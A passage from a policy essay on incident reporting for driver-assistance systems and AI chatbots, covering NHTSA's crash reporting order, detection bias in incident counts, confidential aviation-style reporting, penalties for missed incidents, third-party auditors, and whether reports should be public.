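The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers that sell in the United States, opposed continuing the order in its current form. It said NHTSA had underestimated the burden by counting only the reports companies submit. Carmakers must also review every crash they hear about to see whether it must be reported. Under a separate federal rule, they submitted an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022, though not all of these involved cars with driver assistance.

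The Alliance asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 reporting, arguing that the driver remains in control and that NHTSA has other sources of information about defects. It added that roughly half of new vehicles now offer Level 2 assistance, and that rules covering so many cars should go through a full rulemaking. The argument for a full rulemaking is reasonable, and NHTSA does plan a permanent regulation. Dropping Level 2 reporting would remove the data in which differences in detection are largest, but NHTSA would also lose the crash reports themselves.

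The Alliance also wanted crashes to be reportable only if the system had been on in the five seconds before the crash, instead of the 30 seconds before. This would have excluded Ford's telemetry evidence from Philadelphia, which showed BlueCruise engaged 23 seconds before impact.

The letter argues against the order as a whole, not against H-26-2. H-26-2 would add costs for equipment and data connections, but it could reduce some existing costs. If a crash signal included whether the driver-assistance system was on, staff could quickly dismiss crashes in which it was off.

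Monitoring requirements would also reduce users' privacy. A car would need to send only limited data about a crash, since the time, the place, whether the airbags deployed and the status of the system would cover most of what a manufacturer needs. But Ford's customers can now opt out of sharing data, so a regulator would have to override that choice or accept missing some crashes. The problem is much worse for chatbots, because detecting emotional dependency means analysing months of someone's private conversations, and keeping the evidence means storing them. A law could reduce the risk by requiring vendors to monitor a random sample instead of all traffic. That would be enough to estimate how often common harms occur, but it would miss most individual cases.

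Small firms would pay more relative to their revenue. A monitoring system that cost $2 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $1 billion and 20% at one that earns $10 million. California and New York address this by placing their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to exposure, because a small company can run a companion app with millions of users. A threshold based on hours of use would reflect exposure better.

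Gailmard and colleagues would limit costs differently, by making reports compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest. The definitions would need careful wording. Wei and Heim describe research on American data breach reporting laws. In states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies failed to report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

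### Publishing the context of a count

A regulator can reduce the bias by requiring companies to publish the information readers need to interpret their incident counts, even if no company detects more incidents. The most useful items are how much the company's AI systems are used, what it monitors and how well, and how it learned of each incident.

Of the two invented vendors, Vendor A has 144 recorded incidents and Vendor B has 40, although B's product causes twice as much harm. If both had to publish their detection rates, 80% for A and 20% for B, a reader could adjust for the difference by dividing each vendor's recorded incidents by its detection rate.

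| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 144 | 40 |
| Recorded incidents divided by detection rate | 180 | 200 |
| The same, if both vendors report everything they detect | 200 | 400 |
| True incidents | 200 | 400 |

Publishing detection rates is enough to rank the vendors correctly, but the estimated gap between them is still far too small because B reports only half of what it detects. If the law also requires both vendors to report everything they detect, the estimates are exactly right. A reporting requirement alone leaves the ranking wrong, with 160 records for A and 80 for B.

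A vendor could game this rule by overstating its detection rate. If Vendor B tested its monitor on easy cases and published a rate of 60%, its 80 reported incidents would imply a total of only 133, and B would again look safer than A. The published rate is useful only if someone independent has checked it. A vendor could also inflate its exposure by counting trivial sessions.

The source of each report is harder to fake and takes little effort to provide. NHTSA already asks for it, so the NTSB could tell that Ford was learning of crashes mainly from drivers. Sources also help to show how complete a collection is. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At least ten reporting systems besides the main one contributed. Air-traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports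 and added details to another 7% from other sources.

California and New York could do something similar, since both developers and the public can report incidents to them. If officials matched the two sets of reports, they could estimate what share of incidents the developers had missed. Both states must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

The crash data are now less likely to include exposure figures. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA collect the number of miles driven with automated systems on, along with crashes. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026, classifying it as superseded and NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Its three new recommendations to NHTSA do not include collecting mileage. The Alliance complains that the crash data are of limited use because they are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles driven, but its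 proposed changes do not include supplying mileage.

New York has an easier route because its new AI office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could perhaps ask for exposure and detection rates without a new law.

### Confidential reports and limited immunity

People and companies may report more incidents if they have less to fear from reporting them. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), where pilots, air-traffic controllers and other aviation workers report mistakes and hazards. The FAA regulates aviation, but NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports.

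A pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it to ASRS within ten days can avoid a fine or licence suspension, provided the pilot has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA can still investigate if it learns of the breach in some other way, and it can still find that the pilot broke the rule. The protection is narrow, but it removes much of the risk of reporting.

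ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim say it has provided information that no other source contained. But its counts cannot be used to rank airlines. Reporting is voluntary, so an airline whose pilots trust the system will produce more reports than an equally safe one whose pilots do not. Several crew members may report the same event, and the reports do not include the number of flights without problems. NASA also removes company names, which encourages candid reports but prevents readers from seeing which airline was involved.

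The FAA's voluntary reporting programme, which NASA runs, has also been hard to copy. The US rail regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railways joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener, since they compete fiercely and already hesitate to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

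McGregor argues that AI companies have a particular reason to fear their own records, because people who sue them can demand those records in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. That may well make products safer, but it would not raise the reporting rate.

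A safe harbour, which shields a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions, could change this. It might prevent plaintiffs from using a company's incident report in court while leaving them free to obtain the underlying logs. If the logs were protected too, a company could keep its most damaging evidence out of lawsuits by submitting it with a report. Aviation's immunity protects individuals who made an honest mistake, and a company that has known about a fault for a year and kept selling the product has a much weaker claim to it.

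### Charging more for missed incidents

The AI laws punish companies for failing to report incidents they know about. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that New York's fine applies to, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. If one in five concealed incidents came to light, a $1 million fine would average $200,000 per concealed incident, which may well be less than the cost of defending one lawsuit over a death.

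A larger fine for concealment would encourage companies to report the incidents they find, but it would also give them another reason not to look for incidents. To avoid this, the penalty has to be higher for an incident the company should have found than for one it found and reported. The reduction for reporting must be large, because in the earlier example reporting was worthwhile only if the penalty fell to a fifth of the full amount.

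Deciding what a company should have found is hard, so regulators could start with cases where the company already held the evidence, as Ford did in Philadelphia. They could then extend the higher penalty to companies whose monitoring falls below a minimum standard. A company that met the standard would not face the higher penalty for missing an incident, because even good monitoring misses some.

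The best evidence that such rules can reduce harm comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the encryption loophole. Both figures measure consumers' complaints, so a change in how companies report would not directly alter them. The study did not test a higher penalty for missed incidents, and nobody seems to have tried one for AI.

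Companies could respond by reporting every flag if missing an incident is far worse for them than raising a false alarm. Drug companies do this when they report deaths that probably had nothing to do with the drug. A regulator would then have to reject reports that contain too little to act on. Amazon's million reports of suspected abuse images show how quickly reports could accumulate.

### Could the new auditors test detection?

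In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

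An auditor with access to a company's systems could test detection by inserting known harmful conversations or reading a random sample of real ones. But none of the five dated commitments mentions incidents or how well a company finds them, and none of the dates is for completing an audit. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring team exists and has its written procedures in order without learning whether the team catches 80% of harms or 20%.

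The companies also choose and pay their auditors, so a company could hire a lenient auditor or limit what the auditor examines. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and another auditor makes a similar case for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both work for firms that could gain business from stricter standards, but the conflict of interest they want to address is real.

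State law does not yet fill the gap. The first version of the RAISE Act required large developers to hire outside auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither New York nor California kept such a requirement. California has since passed two laws about auditors, summarised in Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved verifiers that companies may use, with criteria due by May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, from 2029.

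SB 813 offers companies a modest reward for being audited. If a company is later sued over harm, the audit is relevant to its liability but does not settle the matter. If the criteria for verifiers included a test of detection, this reward could partly offset the legal risk of keeping better records.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing at every stage, including after release. The legislature would have to turn most of them into law. A detection test would fit easily into these recommendations, but it would need cases the company had not seen and traffic the auditor had chosen.

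### Public or confidential?

The best argument for publishing incidents by company is that outsiders can then check them. IIHS could test Waymo's safety claims, and Electrek could identify fatal Tesla crashes, because NHTSA names the companies in the crash reports it publishes. Customers and insurers also need to know which company is involved. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential, and the same reasoning could apply to a death linked to a widely used chatbot.

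There is also a strong case for confidential collection. A company that expects headlines has less reason to look for harm or describe it frankly, and Amazon's experience shows how badly the public can misread a count. Publishing some reports would also help attackers by revealing unfixed weaknesses. A regulator can still compare companies using confidential data if it also has their exposure and detection rates. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 similarly, as relying on companies to disclose evidence and letting the government verify it. It adds that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

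Wei and Heim observe that few systems both encourage learning and hold companies to account, and suggest a separate system for each. Severity is a sensible way to divide them. When someone dies or is seriously injured, relatives, doctors or lawyers often already know, so secrecy does less to encourage reporting, and publication lets outsiders look for cases the company left out. With a near miss, usually only the company knows, and the threat of publicity gives it a reason not to look. A regulator could therefore publish severe incidents by company, together with exposure and the source of each report, and keep near misses confidential. Companies would be tempted to classify serious incidents as near misses, so auditors would need to check a sample of the confidential reports.

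California and New York keep even the most severe incidents confidential. Their annual summaries cover so few companies that they may have to leave out a good deal to stop readers from guessing which one had an incident. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify as frontier developers under California's SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.
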